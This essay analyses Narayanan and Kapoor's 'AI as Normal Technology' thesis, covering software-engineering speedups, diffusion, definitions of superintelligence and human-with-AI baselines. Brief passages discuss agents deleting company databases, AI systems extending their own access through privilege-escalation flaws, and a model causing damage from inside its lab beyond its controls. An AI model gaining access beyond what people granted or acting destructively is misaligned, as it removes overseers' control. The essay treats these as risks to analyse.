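Narayanan and Kapoor divide software engineering into three layers, which they call a sandwich. *Decide* covers working out what users need and what the specification should be. *Execute* covers design and programming. *Deliver* covers testing, integrating and maintaining the result, and being accountable for it. Engineers switch among the layers constantly rather than completing them as project phases. AI has reduced the work in the execute layer, which Narayanan said in his keynote was "maybe one-third" of the total to begin with, and left the other two layers largely unchanged.

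Narayanan and Kapoor do not put this into a formula, but Amdahl's law expresses it well. Computer engineers use the law to calculate how much a whole job gains when only part of it gets faster. If *p* is the share of the original time spent on that part, and *s* is how many times faster the part becomes, the whole job speeds up by

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose coding takes up a third of the time on a job and AI makes it ten times faster. Coding then takes a thirtieth of the original total and the rest of the work still takes two-thirds, so the job takes 70 percent as long as before. The overall speedup, S, is 1/0.7, or about 1.43. Even if coding took no time, the other two-thirds would remain and S would reach only 1.5.

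The overall speed-up depends heavily on *p*, the share of developers' time spent coding, which is uncertain. A 2019 paper that Narayanan and Kapoor cite found estimates from 9 to 61 percent. Across that range, a tenfold speed-up in coding makes the whole job between 1.09 and 2.2 times as fast.

A study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, allows a rough check of the formula. Developers who used AI agents wrote eight times as many lines of code but published only 30 percent more releases. If coding is a third of the work and agents make it eight times faster, the formula predicts 41 percent more releases. It would predict 30 percent if coding were about 26 percent of the work. The match is reasonable, but lines of code are a poor measure of speed because an agent may write many more lines than a person would for the same task. Releases also vary in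 size.

The result changes a great deal if AI affects the other layers. The following cases assume that deciding, executing and delivering each took a third of the original time:

| Case | Time the job takes (original = 1) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Coding 10 times faster, nothing else changes | 0.70 | 1.43 |
| Coding takes no time, nothing else changes | 0.67 | 1.50 |
| Coding 10 times faster, deciding and delivering twice as fast | 0.37 | 2.73 |
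| All three layers 10 times faster | 0.10 | 10 |
| Coding 10 times faster, deciding and delivering take a quarter longer | 0.87 | 1.15 |

AI that doubled the speed of deciding and delivering would add far more than AI that perfected the coding. Narayanan thinks deciding and delivering may be taking more time as coding takes less, since engineers have more code to understand and check. If they took 45 percent longer, the whole gain from tenfold faster coding would disappear. Any work that people still do at their own pace also limits the overall speedup. If that work is 5 percent of the original job, the whole job can never go more than 20 times faster.

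Whether software engineering stays near the top of the table therefore depends on how hard deciding and delivering are to automate. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the decide layer to stay thick even as AI makes more decisions. They argue that once AI can make a decision, every competitor can delegate it, so people move on to harder decisions that still give their firm an advantage. In the formula, new work keeps refilling the layer. This is plausible where customers keep wanting more from software, as they have for decades, but it assumes that people will still be better than AI at the harder decisions.

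Narayanan and Kapoor make two arguments about the deliver layer. AI is too unreliable for a team to ship important code that nobody understands, and even if that changes, society can choose to keep people accountable through norms and law. Better models could weaken the first argument, while the second depends on lawmakers, customers and courts, and on firms not finding human supervision too expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor think agents deleting company databases makes news because it is unusual, but they also say that nobody has good data on how often firms leave AI poorly supervised in high-stakes work.

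Amdahl's law also treats the layers as separate, but faster coding may change how people decide what to build. A team that can build three working versions in an afternoon may learn what users want by showing them all three instead of spending weeks writing specifications. Faster execution would then save time on deciding too. The modest gain in GitHub releases suggests that this had not happened on a large scale in the period studied, though later practices could lead to a different result.

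### Reading the adoption figures

In August 2024, generative AI had reached many US adults but took up few of their work hours, as one would expect if access runs ahead of regular use. Large staff cuts due to AI in actual use have been rare, which is consistent with reorganisation coming later still. But the figures would look much the same if AI were simply not useful enough for most jobs. Comparing firms that use the same models but reorganise to different degrees would provide better evidence. The figures on work hours are also more than two years old, and much better models have come out since.

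Vinsel, speaking to historians in November 2026, described adoption as a social process that starts as information spreads and continues as people learn. Hype leads people to experiment, and early adopters show others what is possible. Most people wait until a tool is obviously useful and easy to explain, and they abandon whatever does not work for them. He thinks AI has followed this pattern so far, and he says scholars now know that AI tools help with historical research.

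Vinsel adds that when managers force a tool on their staff, the managers are the real adopters. This helps explain how a firm can adopt AI while little changes in the work. A data scientist at the payments company Block wrote that the company had "shoved AI down everyone's throats", yet she saw very limited gains in productivity. A survey that measures adoption by firm would count Block as an adopter. Vinsel's account covers how people take up a tool, but not what happens when the tool can take over most of a job.

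### Do the stages stay separate?

Narayanan and Kapoor describe innovation and diffusion as a feedback loop rather than a strict sequence of stages. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle, in which better technology let them drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data and then better technology. But this took over two decades, because safety limited how much driving each new version could do. They add that in offices, firms' unwritten knowledge and privacy concerns may mean that AI has to learn separately in each industry or even each company.

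A loop can also speed up once a system is safe enough for wide use, because every new setting supplies more experience. Coding has a fast loop because a computer can run a program and test it within seconds. The loops for electricity, computers and the internet took several decades, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI, though this is a small set of cases. AI laboratories can also use a shorter loop, since their engineers can develop the next model with coding agents without waiting for other firms to adopt the agents. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that AI development already relies heavily on AI, but expect automation there to grow gradually.

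The separation between these stages works least well for sudden harm. In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say that benefits and risks arise "primarily" from deployment, and the guide omits "primarily". Both versions concern deployment, which is not the same as diffusion. Some dangers need only one user, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept in the case of misuse.

Even a criminal may have to do some product development. In the essay's example of a phishing attack, someone has to write software that searches social media for targets, has a model compose the messages and then exploits the stolen passwords. Most of these steps look innocent on their own, and the harm comes from combining them. Coding agents reduce the skill needed for this development work, so the need for it slows attackers less as models improve.

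A laboratory that runs a new model on its own computers is also the model's first adopter. If the model could do serious damage from there, slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would not protect anyone. Events unfold roughly this way in *AI 2027*, where the important changes happen inside one company. Narayanan and Kapoor's account of diffusion is little help against such a danger, so they have to rely on controls inside the laboratory and defences outside it. The account is much more useful for harms that grow with use, such as discrimination by automated decisions or heavy job losses in one occupation.

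Slow diffusion can even help attackers. Hospitals and water companies that take years to change their systems may also take years to install better defences, while attackers need only download a tool. Organisations that fix widely used software can partly make up for this. Google, for example, added language models to the tools it uses to look for flaws in open-source software. Repairing such a flaw can protect many organisations that have never adopted AI, though each still has to install the repaired version.

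A deeper challenge to the thesis is that AI might do the work of adoption itself. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide to the thesis illustrates this work with OpenAI's Forward Deployed Engineers, who help customers such as the farm-machinery maker John Deere fit AI into their operations. theahura says he has yet to hear why AI could not do any given human task, including managing other AIs. He suggests automating each task by paying people to let a company record them doing it, then training the next model on the recordings. If this worked for the engineers who install AI, each better model would also speed up its own installation. An AI that could use an employee's ordinary email and software would also need fewer special products. Narayanan replies to the idea of such "drop-in replacements" that factories gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors until they were redesigned.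 But a capable AI, unlike an electric motor, might be able to plan the redesign.

Some obstacles would remain however skilled AI became, because they depend on who has authority. A regulator still has to approve an application that AI has prepared, and managers and unions may refuse a division of labour that it has designed. Narayanan and Kapoor's stages would then merge in some industries and stay separate in others, depending on how many people have the right to refuse a change.

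New firms could avoid part of the problem because they have no old way of working to change. Investors are already buying dental practices and accounting firms to rebuild them around AI, though Narayanan and Kapoor say it is too early to tell whether this will succeed. Software has very few regulatory barriers, so the stages should merge there first if they merge anywhere. One sign of this would be the number of useful releases starting to rise nearly as fast as lines of code.

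## Is superintelligence a coherent and useful concept?

Narayanan and Kapoor do not think there is a serious possibility of a system that could outthink everyone who runs society's institutions. Slow institutions might not hold back such a system. In their guide, they call superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined", and they list this among the few premises that their economic and safety arguments share. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they make the narrower claim that superintelligent AI is "incoherent as usually conceptualized". But writers have defined the word in several ways, and an objection to one definition may not apply to another.

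### The main definitions

The idea of superintelligence goes back to I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing. In 1965, Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in Chilson and Schwitzgebel, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, 2026). He reasoned that since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better machines, and he called the result an "intelligence explosion".

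The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual modern definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*: an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest". "Virtually" allows a few exceptions, which Good's definition did not, and "of interest" leaves out tasks nobody cares about. Neither definition mentions a scale of intelligence, and a reader could check both task by task. Elsewhere in the book, though, Bostrom relies on a rough scale when he describes a machine reaching the human baseline and later matching humanity's combined intellect.

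Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter took a mathematical route in 2007. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned this into a score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, treated as a rule for choosing its next action from everything it has observed |
| μ | An environment: what happens after each action, and how much reward the agent gets |
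| E | All the environments that a computer program could simulate |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward that the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| K(μ) | The length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ (its Kolmogorov complexity) |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of μ, which halves with each extra bit of program |
| Υ(π) | The agent's intelligence score (the letter is a Greek upsilon) |

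An agent scores well by earning rewards in many environments, and the simpler ones count for more.

The length K(μ) depends on the *reference machine*, the idealised computer that runs the programs. An environment that takes ten bits to describe on one machine may take thirteen on another. Any such machine can run an interpreter for any other, so the two lengths never differ by more than a fixed amount. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg and Hutter co-wrote, says that theorists often treat the choice of machine as irrelevant for this reason, but that it may matter in practice. The choice can matter for the score because the length is an exponent in the environment's weight. With a 100-bit interpreter, that weight could change by a factor of up to 2^100, or about 10^30.

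In an example with only two environments, a trading game and a maze, one agent earns 0.9 in the game and 0.3 in the maze, and a second agent earns 0.3 in the game and 0.9 in the maze. On a machine where the game's program is three bits shorter than the maze's, the game gets eight times the weight, and the first agent scores more than twice as high as the second. The ranking reverses on a machine where the maze's program is three bits shorter, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either machine.

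No program can calculate the score exactly, because none can compute K(μ) for every environment. AIXI, a theoretical agent, achieves the highest possible score. It considers all computable hypotheses about its environment, updates their probabilities as it makes observations, and plans accordingly. AIXI is also incomputable, so engineers can only approximate it. Genewein and colleagues use the score to support the idea of a continuum from human-level AI upwards, and do not apply it literally.

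For the upper part of that continuum, Genewein and colleagues offer a more concrete definition: a superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who worked on a single problem for ten years, and would do so perhaps ten times faster. The experts may use only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could in theory match any superintelligence by building one and giving it the problem. Genewein and colleagues also consider a stricter definition, under which a system is superintelligent if adding a large group of people to it would barely change its performance. They decided against it, partly because readers might wrongly conclude that such a system would not need people. People would still have to direct it towards results they value.

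### Three separate charges

Critics might call superintelligence incoherent, impossible or unhelpful. It is incoherent if its definition is contradictory or omits something needed to tell what fits it. It is impossible if the definition makes sense but nothing will ever fit it. It is unhelpful if people would reason better without the word, even if the concept is sound and the thing can be built. The AI Futures Project blurs the first two objections when it describes Narayanan and Kapoor's position as "somewhere between meaningless and impossible".

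How well each charge works depends on the definition:

| Definition | Incoherent? | Impossible? | Unhelpful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | No, if read task by task | Yes, if read literally: nobody can far surpass perfect play at noughts and crosses | It compares the machine with one person, though experts work in teams |
| Bostrom | Vague about which exceptions "virtually all" allows | Depends on how many tasks leave room for improvement on human performance | It puts very different abilities under one word |
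| Legg and Hutter | No, once someone fixes the reference machine | The top score is out of reach, but a score above the human one may not be | Nobody can compute it |
| Genewein and colleagues | No | An open question | Nobody could afford to run the comparison in full |

Narayanan and Kapoor cannot call every definition of superintelligence incoherent, because they make predictions about superhuman performance themselves. For example, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections. That prediction makes sense only if it is clear what outperforming people at a task means. Good's and Bostrom's definitions rely on the same idea, applied to many tasks at once.

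### Does superintelligence need a single scale?

In a passage of the essay that the AI Futures Project quotes, Narayanan and Kapoor object to pictures that place species along a spectrum of intelligence. They write that intelligence is not well defined, "let alone measurable on a one-dimensional scale." Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. To call a system superintelligent is to place it far above humans on a scale of intelligence.
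2. Such a scale has to combine performance on many tasks into one number.
3. There is no correct way to weight the tasks.
4. So there is no fact about whether a system is superintelligent.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the best case for the third premise. They imagine someone who lists every type of cognitive task, weights each one and combines the results into a single score of, say, 3.56. Someone else could always build an equally plausible model that gave a very different score. Human performance cannot serve as the standard, because people are good at the tasks that their evolution and culture favoured. They cannot detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads, just as a chess program cannot find its way to city hall.

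The table gives scores out of 100 for three invented systems on three tasks, to show how much this matters. Each of the last two columns is a weighted average in which one task counts for half and the other two for a quarter each.

| System | Mathematics | Negotiation | Diagnosis | Equal weights | Mathematics counts half | Negotiation counts half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 50 | 60.0 | 67.5 | 55.0 |
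| B | 60 | 70 | 55 | 61.7 | 61.3 | 63.8 |
| C | 95 | 80 | 70 | 81.7 | 85.0 | 81.3 |

A and B have mixed results. B is slightly ahead if the tasks count equally, but A is ahead if mathematics counts for half, so nobody can say which is more intelligent without first choosing weights. The third premise therefore holds for A and B. But C beats both of them at every task, so it comes first whatever the weights are. It would still come first if an examiner stretched or squeezed the marks on any test, so a mark in mathematics need not be worth the same as a mark in negotiation. Mathematicians call this *dominance*. A system could dominate humans even if nobody had a scale of intelligence, so the first premise is false for Good's definition and for a task-by-task reading of Bostrom's.

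Dominance establishes that C is superior, but not by how much. Anyone who calls C *greatly* superior has to set a margin for each task, such as beating the best human team 99 times in 100. Setting these margins is extra work, but it doesn't require a single scale across tasks.

Bostrom's phrase "virtually all" raises a harder problem. Suppose we add a fourth task, folding laundry, on which B scores 80 and C scores 10. C no longer dominates B, and with equal weights B now leads by 66.3 to 63.8. A single exception matters less as the list of tasks grows. If C led by at least 10 marks on 999 tasks and trailed by 70 on one, B could lead overall only if that one task counted for more than an eighth of the total. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel also doubt that there is a correct way to divide abilities into tasks, and someone could split laundry into 500 tasks. The boundary of "virtually all domains"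 is therefore vague. This is a reason to name the exceptions that matter, as people already do with other vague words, but only a weak reason to call the concept incoherent.

The AI Futures Project makes a similar argument in its reply, drawing on *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines*, a half-joking 2017 paper by Garfinkel and colleagues that applies the usual objections to superintelligence to the idea of a machine larger than a human. Size, like intelligence, has no single measure. A snake may be 40 feet long and six inches wide, and a hot-air balloon is huge but weighs little. Yet a jumbo jet is still larger than a person. Scott Alexander and his co-authors say that there is likewise no answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was certainly smarter than a tree shrew. The analogy shows that a concept can have clear cases at the extremes despite hard cases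 in the middle, but not that AI will become an extreme case.

Dominance cannot rank agents under Legg and Hutter's definition, which covers every computable environment. If two agents ever choose different actions in the same situation, some environment rewards the first agent's choice and another rewards the second's, so neither agent can be ahead everywhere. Even AIXI, which has the best weighted total, does not earn the highest reward in every environment, as Genewein and colleagues point out. The one-scale argument therefore applies to the Legg-Hutter score, which depends on how environments are weighted, and those weights depend on the reference machine.

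Some critics go further and deny that different minds face the same tasks at all. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) contrasts realists, who see intelligence as one universal capacity that systems have to different degrees, with pluralists, who see many capacities, each tied to an environment. A desert ant, for example, gets home by tracking the distance and direction it has travelled, which works on featureless ground but would fail in a forest. A realist says that ants and people solve the same problem, finding a path, by different methods. A pluralist answers that these look like the same problem only to an outside observer.

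If the pluralist is right about this, nobody can compare ants and people task by task, and it makes no sense to say that one dominates the other. The point is much weaker for AI, because people set the tasks. A mathematician and a language model can try to prove the same theorem. Pluralism also has a problem that Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge, which is that if every strategy that works in its own environment counts as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that pluralists should then look at other properties, such as danger.

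The argument that intelligence has no single scale weakens the idea of an intelligence explosion. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that intelligence can't be plotted as an exponential curve without a scale to measure it on. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, avoids this problem because its progress multiplier tracks the speed of research, which can be measured at least roughly. But a rising multiplier shows only that research is getting faster. A forecaster needs separate reasons to think that the resulting systems will also surpass people at persuasion, strategy or medicine.

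### Could anyone build one?

Narayanan's case for impossibility is that many tasks have a ceiling and people are already close to it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, he says nobody will predict the weather precisely a year ahead, because tiny errors in a chaotic system grow until the forecast is worthless. He thinks a surprising number of tasks are like this. He adds that where there is room to improve, people can do so with better tools, including AI. If he is right about most tasks, Bostrom's definition would be coherent, but nothing could meet it, because it requires *greatly* exceeding human performance in virtually all domains.

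We can only learn empirically how many tasks have such a ceiling. One perfectly unpredictable system is not evidence about the design of drugs or computer chips. Genewein and colleagues also insist that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. They list limits from physics, logic and the theory of computation, as well as the time needed for experiments on living things. But they concede that these limits rarely settle whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible.

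Even if AI cannot do a task better than human experts, it may still do it faster and at lower cost. An AI that forecasts elections no better than an expert could still make a million forecasts while the expert makes one. Genewein and colleagues stress that developers can copy a digital system and everything it has learned, and that its advantages over people grow with computing power. They would arguably count a system that only matched experts across a broad range of tasks as a weaker form of superintelligence.

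In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) make a different impossibility argument, against Legg and Hutter's definition. They cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem that no single learning method works best for every problem. They call the definition "not feasible" because an agent with finite energy that tried to master infinitely many tasks would have almost no energy for each one.

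This objection does not apply to the formula, for two reasons. First, Legg and Hutter describe a measure, so one agent can score higher than another without mastering everything. Second, the theorem concerns methods tested on all problems equally, whereas the Legg-Hutter score gives simple environments far more weight. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that a method can do better given assumptions about which problems it will face. The weights are such an assumption, though the trading game and the maze show that it is debatable.

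### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor treat the problem of putting intelligence on a single scale as secondary. In the passage the AI Futures Project quotes, they go on to say that power, not intelligence, is what matters for AI's effects.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues from three premises. The first, which hardly anyone disputes, is that a technology affects society only through what it changes in the world. The second is that capability alone changes little. A brilliant system with no network connection, money or permissions has less power than a mediocre one with access to a company's bank account. The third is that people decide what access a system gets. If all three are true, people can limit the effects of AI without limiting its capability, and debating how intelligent AI will become is mostly a distraction.

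The problem is the third premise. People control a system's access only as long as the system cannot extend it, and some capabilities are means of gaining access. Genewein and colleagues list, among recent achievements of AI, the discovery of nearly a thousand local privilege-escalation flaws in the Linux operating system. Such a flaw lets a program gain permissions that the computer's owner never granted. The AI also drafted the repairs, so the same skill strengthened the defence, but the example shows that capability and access are not independent.

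Persuasion could work the same way on the people who grant permissions. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies with a superintelligence to use it to influence bureaucracies and cut red tape. The AI would not need goals of its own for this. The company would gain the power, and some of the outside obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on would weaken.

Comparisons among people and between species are both poor guides to how much power intelligence would give AI. Among people, intelligence seems a poor predictor of power. Few heads of government are the cleverest person in their country, and luck, money and connections matter a great deal. But the differences in intelligence between individual people are small. The comparison with chimpanzees, which depend on human decisions for their survival while humans don't depend on theirs, suggests that intelligence matters more. However, the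 gap between people and chimpanzees includes thousands of years of accumulated tools and institutions, which AI systems can partly use as well.

The distinction between capability and power is sound, and it clarifies a debate in which one word covers both. Superintelligence could still matter, however, because intelligence may be one of the main ways to gain power. Researchers could test how strong this connection is by giving systems of different capability the same restricted access and recording how much more access each one obtains.

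### Four kinds of progress

Narayanan also objects that people use the arrival of one milestone as evidence that the others are near. In *What will be left for us to work on?* he gives separate reasons for each of the four kinds of progress that he distinguishes:

| Kind of progress | What would count | What Narayanan thinks it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive self-improvement (RSI) | An AI system builds its own successor | Work in a laboratory, which could greatly improve qualities that are easy to check, such as speed |
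| Humanlike AI | AI matches people across many kinds of thinking, including creativity | Advances in qualities for which nobody has a clear test |
| Economically capable AI | AI can do a wide range of valuable work | Reliability, links to existing systems, professionals' unwritten knowledge and changes in regulation |
| Superintelligence | AI far surpasses people, and for example cures cancer | Processes outside the laboratory, such as clinical trials that last 10 to 15 years |

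He doesn't think recursive self-improvement (RSI) would lead to humanlike AI, because self-improvement needs feedback. A system can measure whether a design change makes it faster, but not whether it makes it more creative, because psychologists don't understand human creativity well enough to write a test for it. He suspects that people also have better internal representations of ideas than language models do, and improve them while working on a problem, for instance by sleeping on it. He presents these as hypotheses that need testing.

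He said in July 2026 that language models seemed far from the famous moments of insight in which a scientist connects distant fields. This claim has become harder to defend now that AI has solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The distinction between checkable and uncheckable work still holds, because a computer can check a proof but not whether a research question was worth asking.

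The definition of superintelligence matters most in the step from recursive self-improvement to superintelligence. Narayanan's example is that superintelligence is supposed to cure cancer, but the hard part of a cure is the trial. This objection works against definitions based on results, but not against Bostrom's, which concerns cognitive performance. A system could be far better than every oncologist at designing drugs even if its drugs still needed ten years of trials. It would be superintelligent during those ten years, and people who worry about losing control would already have reason to. Narayanan therefore also needs the claim that external bottlenecks slow the *building* of powerful systems as well as their deployment, and he and Kapoor make that claim in their guide.

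If the four kinds of progress are independent, people who wait for humanlike AI as a warning of superintelligence might get no warning. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whom Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss, argues that humanlike AI is not a necessary step on the way to superintelligence. Today's chatbots surpass people in some ways and fail at things that most adults find easy, and they could become far more capable without ever resembling a normal human mind. Evidence that AI lacks human creativity is therefore little help in judging how close superintelligence is. Genewein and colleagues likewise treat recursive improvement as one of four possible routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, along with more computing power and data, new kinds of algorithm, and large groups of AI agents working together.

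### Newer vocabulary

The charge that the concept is unhelpful does not depend on the other two. Narayanan and Kapoor say in the essay that reliance on the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence has clouded people's reasoning about a world with advanced AI (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). The linguist Emily Bender goes further, arguing in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that even "artificial intelligence" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies. Several writers have proposed replacements for some of these terms.

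Chilson and Schwitzgebel want to drop the sequence of narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence. They call human thinking "familiar intelligence" and AI "strange intelligence", because AI combines superhuman abilities with errors that few people would make, sometimes within the same field. For example, an image classifier may recognise objects under a huge range of conditions but mistake a strawberry for a toy poodle. If intelligence were measured on a single scale, this mistake would place the system far below human level. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think it shows only that the system has a blind spot, as people do for optical illusions. A high IQ test score also proves little about a system's other abilities.

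They expect people to stay ahead at some tasks because AI differs from human thinking, so they consider a general superintelligence much less likely than a very powerful but uneven system. This forecast about which systems will exist presupposes that the idea of superintelligence makes sense. An uneven system could still be dangerous if it were superhuman at hacking and persuasion, even if it couldn't recognise a strawberry. "Strange intelligence" is therefore a useful description of current systems, since it directs attention to their particular abilities.

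Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, want to replace the concept of AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can *learn* to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. They reject AGI because they deny that human intelligence is general. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player of all time, plays badly by a computer's standards, and they argue that people call him good only because other people are worse. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, objected that this confuses general with universal intelligence. He considers the brain general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that with realistic amounts of all three, people can handle only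 a tiny share of possible problems.

The new term shifts attention from what a system can do to how quickly it can learn. This matters for forecasts because a test of today's skills may be a poor guide to next year's. But the term has the same weighting problem. One system may learn languages faster while another learns surgery faster, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave open how to decide which tasks are useful. The term also remains close to the superintelligence worldview, because a machine that could learn to beat people at every human task would nearly meet Good's definition once it had learned to do so.

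Narayanan also still uses the term. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, he says that a visitor from the ancient past would find modern people superintelligent because of their learning and tools, and he hopes for a "co-superintelligence" of people working with AI. Both remarks make sense only if one intelligence can far exceed another. His disagreement with Bostrom is over whether AI acting alone could ever far exceed people who use AI.

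For that dispute, a definition that specifies which humans AI is compared with is more useful than one that mentions only "humans". Genewein and colleagues specify a comparison group, as does the joint statement of November 2025, which defines "strong AGI" relative to top humans. The statement also requires such systems to do virtually everything humans do, which is as vague as Bostrom's "virtually all domains", but the two sides could still give different forecasts of when strong AGI would arrive.

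## Humans with tools as the standard of comparison

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI on its own will far surpass people who have every modern tool, including AI. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they write that there is no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help.

### Why they set biology aside

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan imagines a visitor from the ancient past who would find us superintelligent. Our bodies and brains differ little from those of our distant ancestors, but accumulated knowledge and tools let us alter the planet's climate. Narayanan concludes that in the vast majority of tasks, people are limited by their learning and tools. Since AI is one of those tools, better AI also makes people more capable. He therefore describes a race between people who use AI and AI systems that act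 alone, and thinks people can make sure they win it.

The example of the visitor shows that human ability can rise enormously without any change in biology, which is a good reason to reject the idea of a fixed "human level". But comparing the visitor with a modern person can't show whether, or how much, biology still limits people, because both have the same kind of brain. Testing that would require changing the brain while keeping learning and tools the same. A chimpanzee raised in a house full of books, for example, does not learn to read them. AI systems also differ from brains in speed, memory and other ways, so they might become more capable than people who have the same books and tools.

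### Three kinds of limit

In slides for a talk on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan names three kinds of limit on human abilities, with an example of each: computational limits (chess), intrinsic limits (writing) and knowledge limits (medical research).

Chess players know the rules and can see the whole board, but they cannot examine enough positions in the time they have. A machine can, so it beats them easily. In writing, the limit seems to lie in the task itself. Readers decide how good a condolence letter is, and beyond some point more calculation will not make it better. In medical research, the limit is facts that nobody has yet. Thinking harder does not reveal whether a drug is safe, because someone has to give it to patients and wait. On this account, AI has a decisive advantage only where computation is what limits people, and Narayanan argues that most tasks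 are not limited in this way.

It can be hard to tell which limit applies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* mentions predicting protein structures and proving mathematical theorems, where AI has gone beyond what people had managed, although neither task seemed to depend on speed. Predicting a protein's structure looked like a problem of missing knowledge until AI found the necessary patterns in data that biologists already had. Narayanan could reclassify both tasks as computational, but if he did that after every success, his thesis would predict very little. For a fair test, he would need to classify tasks before AI attempts them.

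Weather is the clearest case of an intrinsic limit. If any error in today's measurements doubled every two days, instruments a thousand times more accurate would extend a useful forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by roughly a thousand. Even a superintelligence would need measurements about 10^55 times more accurate to extend the forecast by a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that elections and other geopolitical events also have a high *irreducible error*, the error that chance would leave even in the best possible forecast. Forecasters often measure error with the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability they gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over many forecasts. Lower is better. If the favourite has a 60 percent chance of winning a match, someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. A perfect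 judge of the odds says 60 percent and scores, on average,

0.6 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.4 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.24

*Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (2026), a newsletter post, argues that for most of the things people care about predicting, a very simple rule captures nearly all of the available accuracy, so even perfect judgement would barely improve a forecaster's score.

New information can still lower the minimum error. Suppose the favourite has an 80 percent chance of winning if her injured knee has healed and 40 percent if it has not, and the two are equally likely. A forecaster who finds out whether the knee has healed can achieve an average error of 0.20. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that the irreducible error depends on the available data, such as the quality of polls. So they are claiming that trained people with simple tools already get nearly everything out of the information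 they have. An AI that found more relevant information could still beat them, unless they were using that AI too.

### Three baselines

"Better than humans" can refer to at least three baselines. The *unaided human* works from memory and judgement. The *human with simple tools* also has aids such as checklists, search engines and basic statistics. The *human with the same AI* can use the system being tested.

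Narayanan and Kapoor use more than one standard of comparison. Their prediction about forecasting elections and persuading people to act against their own interests compares AI with trained people, especially teams, who may have simple automated tools. But their claim about intelligence concerns people who have AI's help. The prediction could therefore be wrong even if the claim about intelligence is right.

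How good an AI's performance looks depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a law firm has 100 contracts, each with one hidden error, and an AI working alone finds 85 of the errors.

| Baseline | Errors the baseline finds | Result for the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided lawyer | 70 | Ahead by 15 |
| Lawyer with a checklist and a search tool | 82 | Ahead by 3 |
| Lawyer with the same AI | 91 | Behind by 6 |

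The AI's score is the same in every row. A newspaper could report that AI beats lawyers while the firm reasonably concludes that it still needs its lawyers.

In the last row, the lawyer and the AI show *complementarity*, which means that they do better together than either does alone. If they had found only 80 errors together, the AI would still have helped the lawyer a great deal, but the firm would have found more errors by using the AI alone. A study that finds a large benefit to professionals from using AI therefore doesn't necessarily show that the professionals still add anything.

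People and AI complement each other only when they make different mistakes. If an AI misses 15 errors in a contract, a lawyer can improve on its result only by finding some of them. She also has to know when to disagree. Suppose the AI classifies 1,000 clauses as safe or risky and gets 850 right, and she overrules it 60 times. If she corrects 40 mistakes and introduces 20, the team gets 870 right. If she corrects 20 and introduces 40, the team gets 830 right, fewer than the AI alone.

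### Is the claim true by definition?

A person who may use an AI can always do at least as well as that AI alone, because she can accept its every answer. This is true however capable the AI is. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls the claim "approximately true by construction", because Narayanan and Kapoor count every improvement in AI as an improvement in people who use AI.

Garfinkel and colleagues had already made this argument in their half-joking paper on machine size: "No machine could ever be larger than that same machine and a human together." They suggested research on stilts and argued that people have no maximum size, since anyone can climb onto someone else's shoulders or put on a thick sweater.

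The same reasoning would give absurd results in chess. A six-year-old who copies a chess program's moves plays as well as the program, but nobody would say she is as good at chess as the program. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that machines dramatically outperform people at chess, and that a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine. So in practice their claim is about complementarity, meaning that they expect the human to add something. This claim could turn out to be false. *AI is Not Normal Technology* dates the end of complementarity in chess to about 2013, some 15 years after the former world champion Garry Kasparov started promoting human-computer teams.

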